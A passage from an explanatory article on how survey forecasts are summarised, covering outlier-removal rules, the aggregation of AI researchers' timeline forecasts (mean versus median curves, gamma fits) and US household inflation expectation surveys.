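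Tukey's rule uses the quartiles, which a few extreme answers can't inflate. It removes any answer more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the lower quartile or above the upper one. With quartiles of 10 and 100 years, the upper limit is 100 + 1.5 × 90 = 235 years, so the rule removes both 1,000 and 1,000,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the quartiles are 1 and 2 and the upper limit is 3.5, or about 3,162 years, so the rule removes only 1,000,000. Under the other quartile convention, which puts the upper quartile at 550, the limit on the ordinary scale is 1,360 years and the rule keeps 1,000.

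A third test replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. The analyst takes each answer's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. For the nine answers, the median distance is 20 years, which becomes about 29.7 after multiplying. The answer of 100 years is 70 above the median, and dividing 70 by 29.7 gives a score of 2.4. A cutoff of 2.5 or 3 keeps this answer, while a cutoff of 2 removes it along with the two largest.

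Finally, the analyst can set a fixed limit on what counts as plausible, such as 500 or 10,000 years.

| Rule | Answers removed | Mean of the rest | Median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations, either scale | none | 111,247 | 30 |
| 1.5 interquartile ranges, log scale | 1,000,000 | 153 | 25 |
| Fixed limit of 10,000 years | 1,000,000 | 153 | 25 |
| 1.5 interquartile ranges, ordinary scale | 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 32 | 20 |
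| Median absolute deviation, cutoff 3 | 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed limit of 500 years | 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 32 | 20 |
| Median absolute deviation, cutoff 2 | 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 21 | 15 |

The means differ by a factor of more than 5,000 and the medians by a factor of two. The log scale seems more sensible for waiting times, because people's estimates of them differ by multiples. On the ordinary scale, Tukey's lower limit for these answers is −125 years, so the rule could never remove an answer for being too early.

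These tests can remove too many answers when many people give the same one. In the 2011 survey, the quartiles for the probability that God exists were 0, 0 and 1 percent, and the mean was 5.64 percent. Tukey's rule would have deleted every answer above 2.5 percent, including those of most of the 39 self-described theists, assuming they answered consistently. To catch careless or joking respondents, the 2023 survey asked for the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. All three quartiles were 0, so the rule would have removed every nonzero answer. That includes the two answers of about 100 percent, but also any answer of 0.01 percent from someone who tries never to say 0.

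### Choosing the rule after seeing the answers

Fixed limits are the easiest rules to explain, but also the easiest to abuse. Some limits follow from the question, such as the number of minutes in a day, but nothing in the meaning of "Singularity" allows the year 2500 and rules out the year 10,500. The LessWrong surveys had a different upper limit each time. In 2022 the author removed years with more than four digits, in 2023 those from 2500 onwards, and in 2024 those after 3000. The author admitted in 2023 that the cutoff was arbitrary and that another choice could have moved the mean either way.

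Even excluding past dates, which looks safer, can remove defensible answers. In 2023, another question asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. Removing answers of 2023 or earlier excluded 31 of 425 people, and the author conceded that those who thought AI could already do this had a point about the wording.

*2014 Survey Results* describes the mean for the Singularity as "almost entirely dependent on which stupid responses we choose to delete as outliers". The reported mean, 2143, looks plausible and lies inside the interquartile range, but one would expect that if the people deleting answers stopped once the result looked reasonable. An analyst who expects the Singularity this century will find an answer of 3000 less plausible than a sceptic does, so even an honest analyst's opinion can affect the published mean.

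Deleting late dates also makes the mean earlier, so if the cutoff changes from year to year, a trend in the means partly reflects those changes. The LessWrong mean fell from 2143 in 2014 to 2059 in 2022. We can conclude that opinion shifted only because all three quartiles also moved earlier, by 25 to 90 years.

An analyst can avoid most of this by writing down the rule before the answers arrive and publishing the summary with and without it. The 2024 survey did something like this for its probability questions by asking for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads, to identify people who were using the wrong format. Of 261 people, 255 wrote 50 and four wrote 0.5. Such a test relies on a question with a known answer, so an unusual view of the Singularity does not affect the result.

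### Asking about "whether" and "when" separately

Surveys can avoid many of the deletions by asking a better question, for example one that lets people answer "never". The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, allowed this answer in a survey at a 2011 conference, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*. The institute asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The quartiles for the 50 percent date were 2040, 2050 and 2080. Since "never" is later than every year, an analyst can rank those answers after all the dates, and the median is still a date as long as fewer than half of the respondents choose "never".

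Polls can also replace the empty box with a list. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, which users of the Effective Altruism Forum answered in 2025, offered 19 years ranging from 2026 to 2300, followed by "later" and "never". The median was 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts and 2038.5 for the Singularity. The list prevented answers such as 10²⁰, but it did not make the question easier to think about. One participant was sure that expert-level AI would not arrive by 2035 but had no idea how to choose a median year. They tried a random number generator, which gave 2158 and then 2083, and could see no reason to prefer either. A list also still combines whether the event will happen with when, so somebody who gives it a 50.01 percent chance of ever happening has to choose "later", even if they expect it soon or not at all.

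Asking two questions solves that problem. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public, asked both in its eighth wave in April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

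The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 80 percent and 2050 for experts, and 80 percent and 2047 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The experts also put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier, again supposing that it happens. These two years describe a typical expert's uncertainty, whereas the LessWrong quartiles describe how far people disagree with one another.

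Under this design, a person who is almost evenly split on whether AGI will arrive can write 50.01 percent and 2050 instead of an enormous year. Respondents also know in advance that the limit is 2100. Anyone who expects AGI in 2300 gives a low probability in the first part, so the analyst has no extreme year to delete. However, the survey can't distinguish that person from someone who expects AGI never to arrive.

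If a single expert gave both median answers, 80 percent and 2050, that expert's chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. The expert's unconditional even-odds date would be later, at around 2057. Multiplying the medians in this way can give the wrong result for a group, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 30, 80 and 95 percent that an event happens before 2100. Given that it does, their probabilities that it happens by 2050 are 20, 50 and 90 percent, in some order. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, and their product is 40 percent. If the second answers are in the same order as the first, the experts' overall probabilities for 2050 are about 6, 40 and 86 percent, with a median of 40. If the first and third experts swap their second answers, the overall probabilities are 27,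 40 and 19 percent, with a median of 27. If the second answers are instead 20, 90 and 50 percent, the median is about 48.

The median year also gives equal weight to everyone who answers the year question. An expert who thinks AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving this century affects it as much as one who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive. To find the group's median chance of AGI by 2050, an analyst has to combine each person's probability and year before taking the median.

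## AI researchers' forecasts of when machines could do all human work

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks each respondent for three points instead of one, enough to draw a rough cumulative distribution for each person before combining the distributions. The research group AI Impacts has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the best documented, and several of its raw answers are as extreme as any in the LessWrong data.

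For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to the researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The 2,778 who replied were 15 percent of those with working email addresses. Their forecasts are now dated, and are more useful for comparing methods than for prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, though by less than superforecasters had. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon" in October 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

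### Two definitions and two question forms

The researchers asked some people about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions describe the same achievement, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it.

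An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. In all three published rounds, it was more than sixty years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

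The researchers also randomly gave each respondent one of two question forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, people gave the number of years until the event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. In the fixed-years form, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For tasks the last figure was 40 years, because of a mistake in an early survey that the researchers kept for consistency.)

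### The raw answers

Adamczewski published the raw answers for both definitions in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The table gives the years that respondents entered in the fixed-probabilities form. The 15th percentile is the year that 15 percent of respondents were at or below, and the 85th is the year that 85 percent were at or below.

| Question | Mean (years) | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
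|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, 10% chance | 508,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Occupations, 50% chance | 784,000 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Occupations, 90% chance | 1,010,000 | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Tasks, 10% chance | 41 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Tasks, 50% chance | 1,310 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Tasks, 90% chance | 457,000 | 15 | 50 | 100 |

The mean forecast for an even chance of automating all occupations is 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues replaced those answers with 100,000,000 years. These replacements could produce the gap even if hardly anyone typed a number in the hundreds of thousands.

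The means for occupations are close to what a handful of "never" answers would produce if each were replaced with 100 million years. Of the 774 people who answered about occupations, roughly 387 had the fixed-probabilities form. Among 387 answers, two of 100 million would add 517,000 years to the mean, three would add 775,000, and four would add 1,034,000. It is therefore likely that about two people thought the chance would never reach 10 percent, three that it would never reach 50 percent, and four that it would never reach 90 percent. The mean for a 50 percent chance was 784,000 years, so three answers probably account for most of it, and its size depends on the replacement value the researchers chose. If they had replaced "never" with one million years, those three answers would have added about 7,750 years to the mean.

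The mean for tasks was much smaller, at 1,310 years, apparently because nobody answered "never" for a 50 percent chance. About 857 people answered that question, so by the same arithmetic a single "never" would have raised the mean by more than 100,000 years.

Grace and colleagues also corrected other answers. Some people had entered a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form asked for a number of years, so the researchers subtracted 2023 from answers between 2000 and 3000. This correction might have fixed some of the LessWrong dates. It has a minor drawback, since it would turn a sincere answer of 2,500 years into 477. The researchers also found 196 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for an event that can only happen once, and removed those answers.

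In the fixed-years form, no answer can exceed 100 percent, so the means are far less extreme.

| Question | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, within 10 years | 6% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Occupations, within 20 years | 12% | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Occupations, within 50 years | 25% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Tasks, within 10 years | 18% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Tasks, within 20 years | 35% | 4% | 30% | 75% |
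| Tasks, within 40 years | 55% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Answers given as probabilities implied later dates than answers given as years. For tasks, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put the even-odds date 20 years away, but among respondents given fixed years, the median probability did not reach 50 percent until year 40. For retail salespeople, the median probability of automation by 2043 was 50 percent, yet about 85 percent of those asked for an even-odds date gave 2043 or earlier. This difference is in the answers themselves, so no choice of summary can remove it.

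### Fitting a curve to three points

The two forms produce different kinds of number, years in one and probabilities in the other, so an analyst can't simply put them in one list. Grace and colleagues turned every response into a full curve first. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative distribution is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where t is the number of years, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes it rise to exactly 100 percent. For each person, a computer searches for the k and θ that make the curve pass as close as possible to the three points. It measures closeness by squaring the three gaps between the person's probabilities and the curve's, and adding them up.

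The median answers for tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent. For someone who gave those answers, the curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits well, giving probabilities of about 10, 50 and 88 percent at those years.

Fitting a gamma curve can also badly distort a respondent's answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two sensible points but usually not through three. It must also reach 100 percent eventually, and some people don't believe that full automation is certain. Suppose a respondent answers 10 years, 40 years and "never" for the 10, 50 and 90 percent points, perhaps because they give full automation a 70 percent chance of ever happening. "Never" is then replaced with 100 million years. Any reasonable gamma curve is at 100 percent by then, so it misses the third point by ten percentage points, and the best fit is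 the curve that matches the first two points exactly. That curve reaches 90 percent after about 105 years, which turns the respondent's "never" into a date in the early 2100s.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real fits. When the gamma curve could not match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10 or 90 percent point. One person gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which changes the odds from 9:1 to about 5,000:1. Adamczewski blames the squared gaps, which give a difference of five percentage points the same weight at 50 percent as at 99 percent. He estimates that they produced extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of responses.

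To avoid this, Adamczewski tried a measure of closeness that penalises errors near 0 and 100 percent more heavily, several other standard families of curves, and a family of "flexible" curves that always pass through all three points. None changed the combined forecast much. Adamczewski says the reason is not fully clear, but part of it may be that the combined forecast is an average of probabilities, and an error that is very large in odds can be small in percentage points. If 15 percent of the curves were ten percentage points too high in some year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

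### Averaging the probabilities at each year

For each future year, the researchers take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities from every person's curve. These means form a new curve, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the "aggregate forecast". The headline date is the year when this curve reaches 50 percent.

The 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, already averaged individual beliefs in this way, and put an even chance of automating all occupations 122 years away. The three published rounds give these dates:

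| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An answer of 100 million years can have very little effect on this average, because it is a mean of probabilities and one respondent among 774 can move it by at most 0.13 percentage points. Someone who expects full automation in a million years and someone who expects it in a billion both add practically nothing to the average for 2100, so it doesn't matter which number stands for "never". Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to that number.

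Suppose each of the nine people whose waiting times appear in the first section is certain of their answer, so that each curve jumps from 0 to 100 percent in a single year. The average of the nine curves is then the share of people whose date has passed, so it crosses 50 percent at the median date. It is 4/9 after 20 years and 5/9 after 30, which puts the median at 30 years, whereas the mean was 111,247 years.

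The two differ when people are uncertain, as most are. In the next example, three people's curves have the form t/(t + m) used earlier, where m is the number of years until that person's probability reaches 50 percent. For the first two people, m is 10 and 50 years, and for the third it varies.

| Third person's even-odds date (years) | Group's date from averaging probabilities | Mean of the three dates | Median of the three dates |
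|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47 | 87 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 79 | 333,353 | 50 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 79 | 333,333,353 | 50 |

If the third person changes their answer from 200 years to a million, the group's date moves back by 32 years, which is a lot of influence for one member of a group of three. Raising the answer further, to a billion years, doesn't change the group's date.

The limit applies to probabilities, though, and where the average curve is nearly flat, a small change in probability can still move the date by many years. When Adamczewski reran the published method for occupations, the curve passed 50 percent in 2110 (the original figure was 2116) and did not pass 80 percent until 2843, 733 years later. At that average rate, one respondent's 0.13 points move the date by about three years, compared with a few weeks on the steeper curve for tasks.

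People who say "never" also lower the later part of the averaged curve. If a tenth of respondents put the probability at zero in every year, the others must average 56 percent for the group average to reach 50 percent, and 89 percent for it to reach 80. If more than a fifth answer this way, the group average never reaches 80 percent. The year at which the averaged curve passes 80 percent therefore has a much lower breakdown point than the year at which it passes 50.

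Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers of 2022 and 2023 using Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means and so is less affected by huge answers than a t-test. The trimmed mean for the even-odds date fell by 12.5 years for tasks (95 percent confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for occupations (13 to 62). The shift towards earlier dates therefore did not come from a few people who stopped writing "never".

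### Averaging the years at each probability

An analyst could instead use horizontal aggregation, which means fixing a probability and averaging the years at which people's curves reach it. Adamczewski calls the other method, fixing a year and averaging the probabilities, vertical aggregation.

If one person is certain that the event will happen in 2030 and another is certain of 2050, averaging their probabilities gives a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 100 percent chance by 2050, which preserves their disagreement. Averaging their years instead gives certainty about 2040, a date both people rule out.

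Horizontal averaging also reintroduces the problem of huge dates, because years have no upper limit. Applying it to the answers about occupations gives an even-odds date 784,000 years away. Adamczewski concluded that the median was the only workable way to combine the years.

The median of the probabilities gives the same curve as the median of the years. Adamczewski noticed this and suspected that it was a theorem, but had no proof and invited readers to send one. The proof is short for an odd number of respondents.

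Let there be n = 2k + 1 people. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that person i gives to the event by year t, and Qᵢ(p) for the first year in which person i's curve reaches the probability p. If it never does, count Qᵢ(p) as infinite. A cumulative curve never falls, so it has reached p by year t exactly when the first year in which it does so is no later than t:

Fᵢ(t) ≥ p if and only if Qᵢ(p) ≤ t

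(If a curve jumps in some year, it counts as having jumped by that year.)

The vertical median for year t is the middle one of the 2k + 1 probabilities, so it is at least p exactly when at least k + 1 people have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p. The horizontal median for probability p is the middle one of the 2k + 1 years, so it is no later than t exactly when at least k + 1 people have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t. By the line above, these are the same people, so the vertical median is at least p exactly when the horizontal median is no later than t. The two methods therefore give the same curve.

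The proof only counts people on either side of a line, so it still works if some curves are flat for centuries or never reach p. It fails for means because they depend on the distances between answers, and distances in years don't match distances in probability. The proof also works for quartiles, but the order reverses because the people with the lowest probabilities for a given year are those with the latest dates. The lower quartile of the probabilities therefore corresponds to the upper quartile of the dates.

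With an even number of people, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle answers, so taking the median of probabilities can give a different date from taking the median of dates. With only two people, the median is the mean and has all the same weaknesses. Suppose two people give the probability after t years as t/(t + 10) and t/(t + 1,000). The midpoint of their probabilities reaches 50 percent after 100 years, but the midpoint of the dates when each person's probability reaches 50 percent is 505 years. If the second person's date is a million years instead of a thousand, the two results are 3,162 and 500,005 years.

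An analyst can restore the agreement by always taking the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle dates, or always taking the higher probability and the earlier date. The survey's published counts are both even, with 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations. The two middle answers in groups that large are usually almost identical, so the choice matters only for a year when very few answers are near the middle.

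### Median and mean curves compared

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and the flexible curves, and pools the answers about tasks and occupations. The table compares it with the published method.

| Analysis | Year of 20% chance | Year of 50% chance | Year of 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
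| Both pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In the last row, the group's forecast rises from 20 to 80 percent over 55 years, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations under the published method. The narrower range comes from using the median, and pooling two groups that disagree can't explain it. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it.

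The reason is that the answers for any one year were lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities that all occupations would be automated, and a minority who gave high ones pulled the mean up. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain that it would have happened, and a minority of doubters pulled the mean down. For years around 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near 0 and near 100 percent.

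When opinion is split like that, the median can rise very quickly. Suppose that 40 of 100 people are certain that an event will have happened by 2060, that 55 are certain it will have happened by 2100, and that at each date the rest are certain it will not have. Between those years the mean rises from 40 to 55 percent, while the median rises from 0 to 100. The nine people who were each certain of their waiting times are an even more extreme case. Their median curve jumps from 0 to 100 percent at exactly 30 years, although their answers range from 5 years to a million.

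A steep median curve therefore doesn't show that the experts are confident or that they agree. It may not match any one expert's forecast, because the expert in the middle can change from one year on the curve to the next. The mean curve reflects the disagreement, so it is better for someone who has to plan for the event and can't tell which experts are right. The median suits a reader who wants to know the middle opinion in the profession.

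Adamczewski claims little more for the median than convenience, and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. The median gives the same curve in both directions, which makes it consistent but not necessarily accurate.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme opinions a great deal of weight, while the ordinary mean of probabilities discounts them. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean directly, because in nearly every year many of the curves were practically at 0 or 100 percent, so the probabilities had to be winsorized first. With a limit of about 1:10, which counts anything below 10 percent as 10 and anything above 90 as 90, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean for both definitions, which shows how much the ordinary mean discounts extreme opinions.

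The choice of limits also changes the result for five made-up answers of 0, 0, 10, 60 and 100 percent. Their mean is 34 percent. Their geometric mean of odds is 31 percent if the limits are 10 and 90 percent, 22 percent if they are 1 and 99, and 15 percent if they are 0.1 and 99.9. Adamczewski considers a limit of 1:10 extreme for this survey, since half of the respondents had to say when the probability would reach 10 and 90 percent. It would be odd for the researchers to ask about those probabilities and then distrust anything beyond them. But with wider limits, the result depends on which ones the analyst chooses, so Adamczewski rejected the method for headline figures.

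Taking the mean plays down extreme probabilities, which is an advantage if the people who gave them were overconfident. Adamczewski's analysis puts the upper quartile for automation by 2103 at 100 percent, so it treats about a quarter of the experts as certain or nearly so. A comment on the forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* argues that this figure is too high. In the commenter's view, someone who writes 0 may mean a very small number, but it would be strange to write 100 percent and mean something like 90, so these experts are probably overconfident.

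Adamczewski is much more confident that the graphs should also show the spread of opinion. The band around the average curve in the published graphs was a 95 percent confidence interval for the average, which gets narrower as more people take part, even if they disagree just as much. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph, so Adamczewski shades the middle half instead. The median probability of automation by 2048 is 20 percent, with the middle half of experts ranging from 1 to 60 percent. For automation by 2103, the median is 80 percent and the middle half ranges from 25 to 100 percent.

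### One headline date or two

The published 50 percent date for tasks is 2047, and Adamczewski's is 2073. Nearly all of this difference comes from pooling the two definitions. Adamczewski's median and flexible curves give 50 percent dates very similar to the published ones when the definitions are kept separate. The choice between mean and median mainly affects the 20 and 80 percent dates.

Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations because readers were mostly using only the ones about tasks. Of 20 articles citing the survey, seven gave a date for either definition. Six of these reported only the date for tasks, and one also reported the much later date for occupations. Publishing the two dates separately lets people pick the one they like, though it may look more careful. Fewer people had been asked about occupations, so Adamczewski resampled those answers to give the two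 definitions equal weight.

The objection to pooling is that the two groups may have been thinking about different things, in which case 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already combine the two question forms, although the even-odds date for tasks is 17 years away in one form and 34 in the other. That is a fair reply to an objection to pooling in principle, but the gap between the definitions is far larger, at 69 years, and a reader who sees only 2073 will not know about it. Adamczewski claims moderate confidence in this change, which seems about right. It would be safer to print the two separate dates beside the pooled one.

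Published forecasts use "median" in two senses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, call 2047 and 2116 "median" years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also puts "the median" at 2047. These are the years in which the mean of everyone's probabilities reaches 50 percent, not the middle expert's answer. For occupations, the middle answer in the fixed-probabilities form was 70 years, or 2093, 23 years earlier than the published 2116. The 2030 median for human-level AI in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is instead the median of the individual forecasters' own medians. That survey also had different participants and defined human-level AI by cognitive tasks alone, so the gap between 2030 and 2047 reflects more than a change of opinion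 since 2023.

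## Household inflation forecasts in the United States

Two large surveys ask American households how fast they expect prices to rise. In April 2025, the median forecast for the next year was 6.5 percent in the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers and 3.6 percent in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2 percent inflation. It watches these surveys because households that expect high inflation may demand higher pay or buy early, which can push prices up.

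Extreme answers are milder in household inflation surveys than in surveys about AI. A household's forecast of 15 percent inflation is far from the middle, but it distorts the mean far less than a date 100 million years away. Analysts can therefore reasonably use either the mean or the median, and economists disagree about which to use.

### A single number or a set of probabilities

The University of Michigan's *Surveys of Consumers* (2015), a phone questionnaire, asked people whether prices in general would go up, go down or stay where they were over the next 12 months, and then asked for a single number, the percentage change they expected. A second set of questions covered the next 5 to 10 years. People who said "stay the same" got a follow-up question, since some of them meant that prices would keep rising at the same rate.

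When a one-year answer was above 5 percent, the interviewer read it back and asked whether it was correct. For the longer period, the interviewer asked whether the figure was per year or the total. Someone who expects prices to rise 30 percent in total over ten years expects only about 2.7 percent a year, so this question can turn an apparent extreme into an ordinary forecast. Interviewers did not ask people who answered 4 percent whether they meant the total, so the check mostly lowers the results.

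Between April and July 2024, Michigan moved from phone calls to web forms. Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, compared the two methods over seven years when the university used both. The correlation over time was 0.94 for one-year forecasts and 0.81 for five-year ones, so the two series tended to rise and fall together but could still differ in level. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024), Michigan made no adjustment for the change because no single correction would suit every question and every user.

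The extreme answers seem to have changed more than the middle ones. A mid-2025 Bloomberg article, republished by Advisor Perspectives, reports that the share of people expecting long-run inflation above 15 percent more than doubled with the switch, to 10 percent. This may be because people give more favourable answers to a friendly interviewer, an effect Hsu describes for surveys in general.

*An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) describes the New York Fed's panel of about 1,300 household heads, who answer online every month for up to a year. Respondents first say whether they expect inflation or deflation, and at what rate. They then give probabilities by dividing 100 percent among ten ranges, from deflation of 12 percent or more to inflation of 12 percent or more.

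Analysts fit a curve to each person's probabilities. If the person used three or more ranges, they fit a beta distribution, which has a single peak, can lean either way, and has a lowest and a highest possible value. They fit a triangle if the person used two neighbouring ranges and a flat line if the person used only one. The outermost ranges are open-ended, so the analysts end the beta curve at -38 and 38 percent. Someone who expects 60 percent inflation therefore can't be assigned an expected rate above 38 percent, which is much like winsorizing at a fixed limit. Armantier and colleagues found that their results were generally not sensitive to the choice of limit.

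The mean of each curve is that person's expected inflation rate, and the headline figure is the median of those means across the panel. The analysts weight respondents so that the panel matches American household heads by income, education, region and age. Before weighting, college graduates made up 54 percent of the panel, compared with 32 percent of household heads. The analysts don't delete or recode outliers, which Armantier and colleagues give as a reason for publishing a median.

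Nearly everyone answers in whole numbers, so even the median can stay the same for months and then jump by a full point. The New York Fed avoids this by interpolating. It gives each answer a position, equal to the share of people who gave lower answers plus half the share who gave that answer, and then interpolates between answers to find the value at 50 percent. Suppose 30 out of 100 people expect 2 percent, 25 expect 3, 20 expect 4, and the rest expect more. The ordinary median is 3 and the interpolated median is 3.33. If eight people then move from 3 to 4, the ordinary median jumps to 4, while the interpolated median rises to 3.51.

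### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Michigan's headline figure is also a median, so the difference between the two surveys' headline figures can't come from one using a mean and the other a median. FRED's *University of Michigan* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's database, labels the one-year series a median, although Econbrowser's *Inflation Expectations Short and Long* (2026) mistakenly labels it a mean.

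The table gives the medians for three months. Michigan's figures come from its releases, as reported by MishTalk, FRED, Econbrowser and Fibre2Fashion's *Long-run inflation expectations in US soften over Nov-Dec 2025* (2026). The New York Fed's figures come from the April 2025 release of its *Survey of Consumer Expectations*, investingLive and Quartz (2026).

| Median forecast (percent) | April 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
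|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, next year | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| New York Fed, next year | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Michigan, next 5 to 10 years | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| New York Fed, five years ahead | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The rise in early 2025 followed news about tariffs, which about two-thirds of Michigan's respondents mentioned without prompting. In 2026 the trigger was rising gasoline prices amid continuing supply disruptions in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (2026). Both times, Michigan's medians moved much more than the New York Fed's.

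Michigan's long-run median can also change a lot within a month. In May 2025 it fell from 4.6 percent in the preliminary results to 4.2 percent in the final results, and in May 2026 it rose from 3.4 percent to 3.9 percent.

Hsu (2025) compared several summaries of Michigan's long-run answers in *June 2025 Update*. All use only web interviews, going back to 2017, so the switch from phone to web can't explain the changes. Hsu gives monthly figures for the median but only charts for the other summaries.

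| Summary of the long-run answers | Change in May and June 2025 | Compared with the 2022 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Median | fell from 4.4 percent in April to 4.0 in June | equal in June, higher as a three-month average |
| Mean | fell slightly | just above the highs of 2022 and 2023 |
| 75th percentile | levelled off | about equal as a three-month average |
| Share expecting 15 percent or more | fell slightly | higher as a three-month average |
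| Interquartile range | narrowed | slightly lower |

The median, the mean, the 75th percentile and the share of very high answers all rose in the first months of 2025, so the increase does not depend on the choice of summary. But the summaries differ on how 2025 compares with 2022. The 75th percentile only matched its earlier peak, while the share expecting inflation of 15 percent or more exceeded its own. That share was about a fifth of respondents, according to Advisor Perspectives, so the extra pessimism was partly among people in the top quarter. The interquartile range, which excludes the top quarter, suggested slightly less disagreement than in 2022.

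Over the same months, the median five-year inflation forecast in the New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations* fell from 2.7 percent in April to 2.6 in June, then rose to 2.9 in July, according to the survey's July release.

How a survey asks about inflation, and whom it asks, can matter more than how the analyst summarises the answers. In May 2026 the Michigan and New York Fed medians were 1.3 points apart, while the mean and median of a third survey, by the Conference Board, were about one point apart. Econbrowser (2026) reads a mean of about 6.2 percent and a median of 5.2 percent off the Conference Board's chart, and contrasts both with a Michigan "mean" of 4.8 percent. The Michigan figure is actually a median, so it should be compared with the Conference Board's median, which is only 0.4 points higher.

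### The case for the mean

In *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, a post on a University of Texas website, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025) argue that Michigan's results are right and that the New York Fed's are too low. Their own quarterly surveys of around 20,000 households show about the same movements as Michigan's, as does a separate survey by the Cleveland Fed.

They blame three choices for the New York Fed's low figures. The first is the use of the median, which in their words "throws away all the information in the right tail". Suppose that 90 percent of people expect 3 percent inflation and 10 percent expect 15 percent. If the second group doubles to 20 percent of the sample, the mean rises from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, but the median stays at 3 percent. With 1,000 respondents in each sample, the difference between two such means would typically vary by about 0.2 points by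 chance, so a rise of 1.2 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

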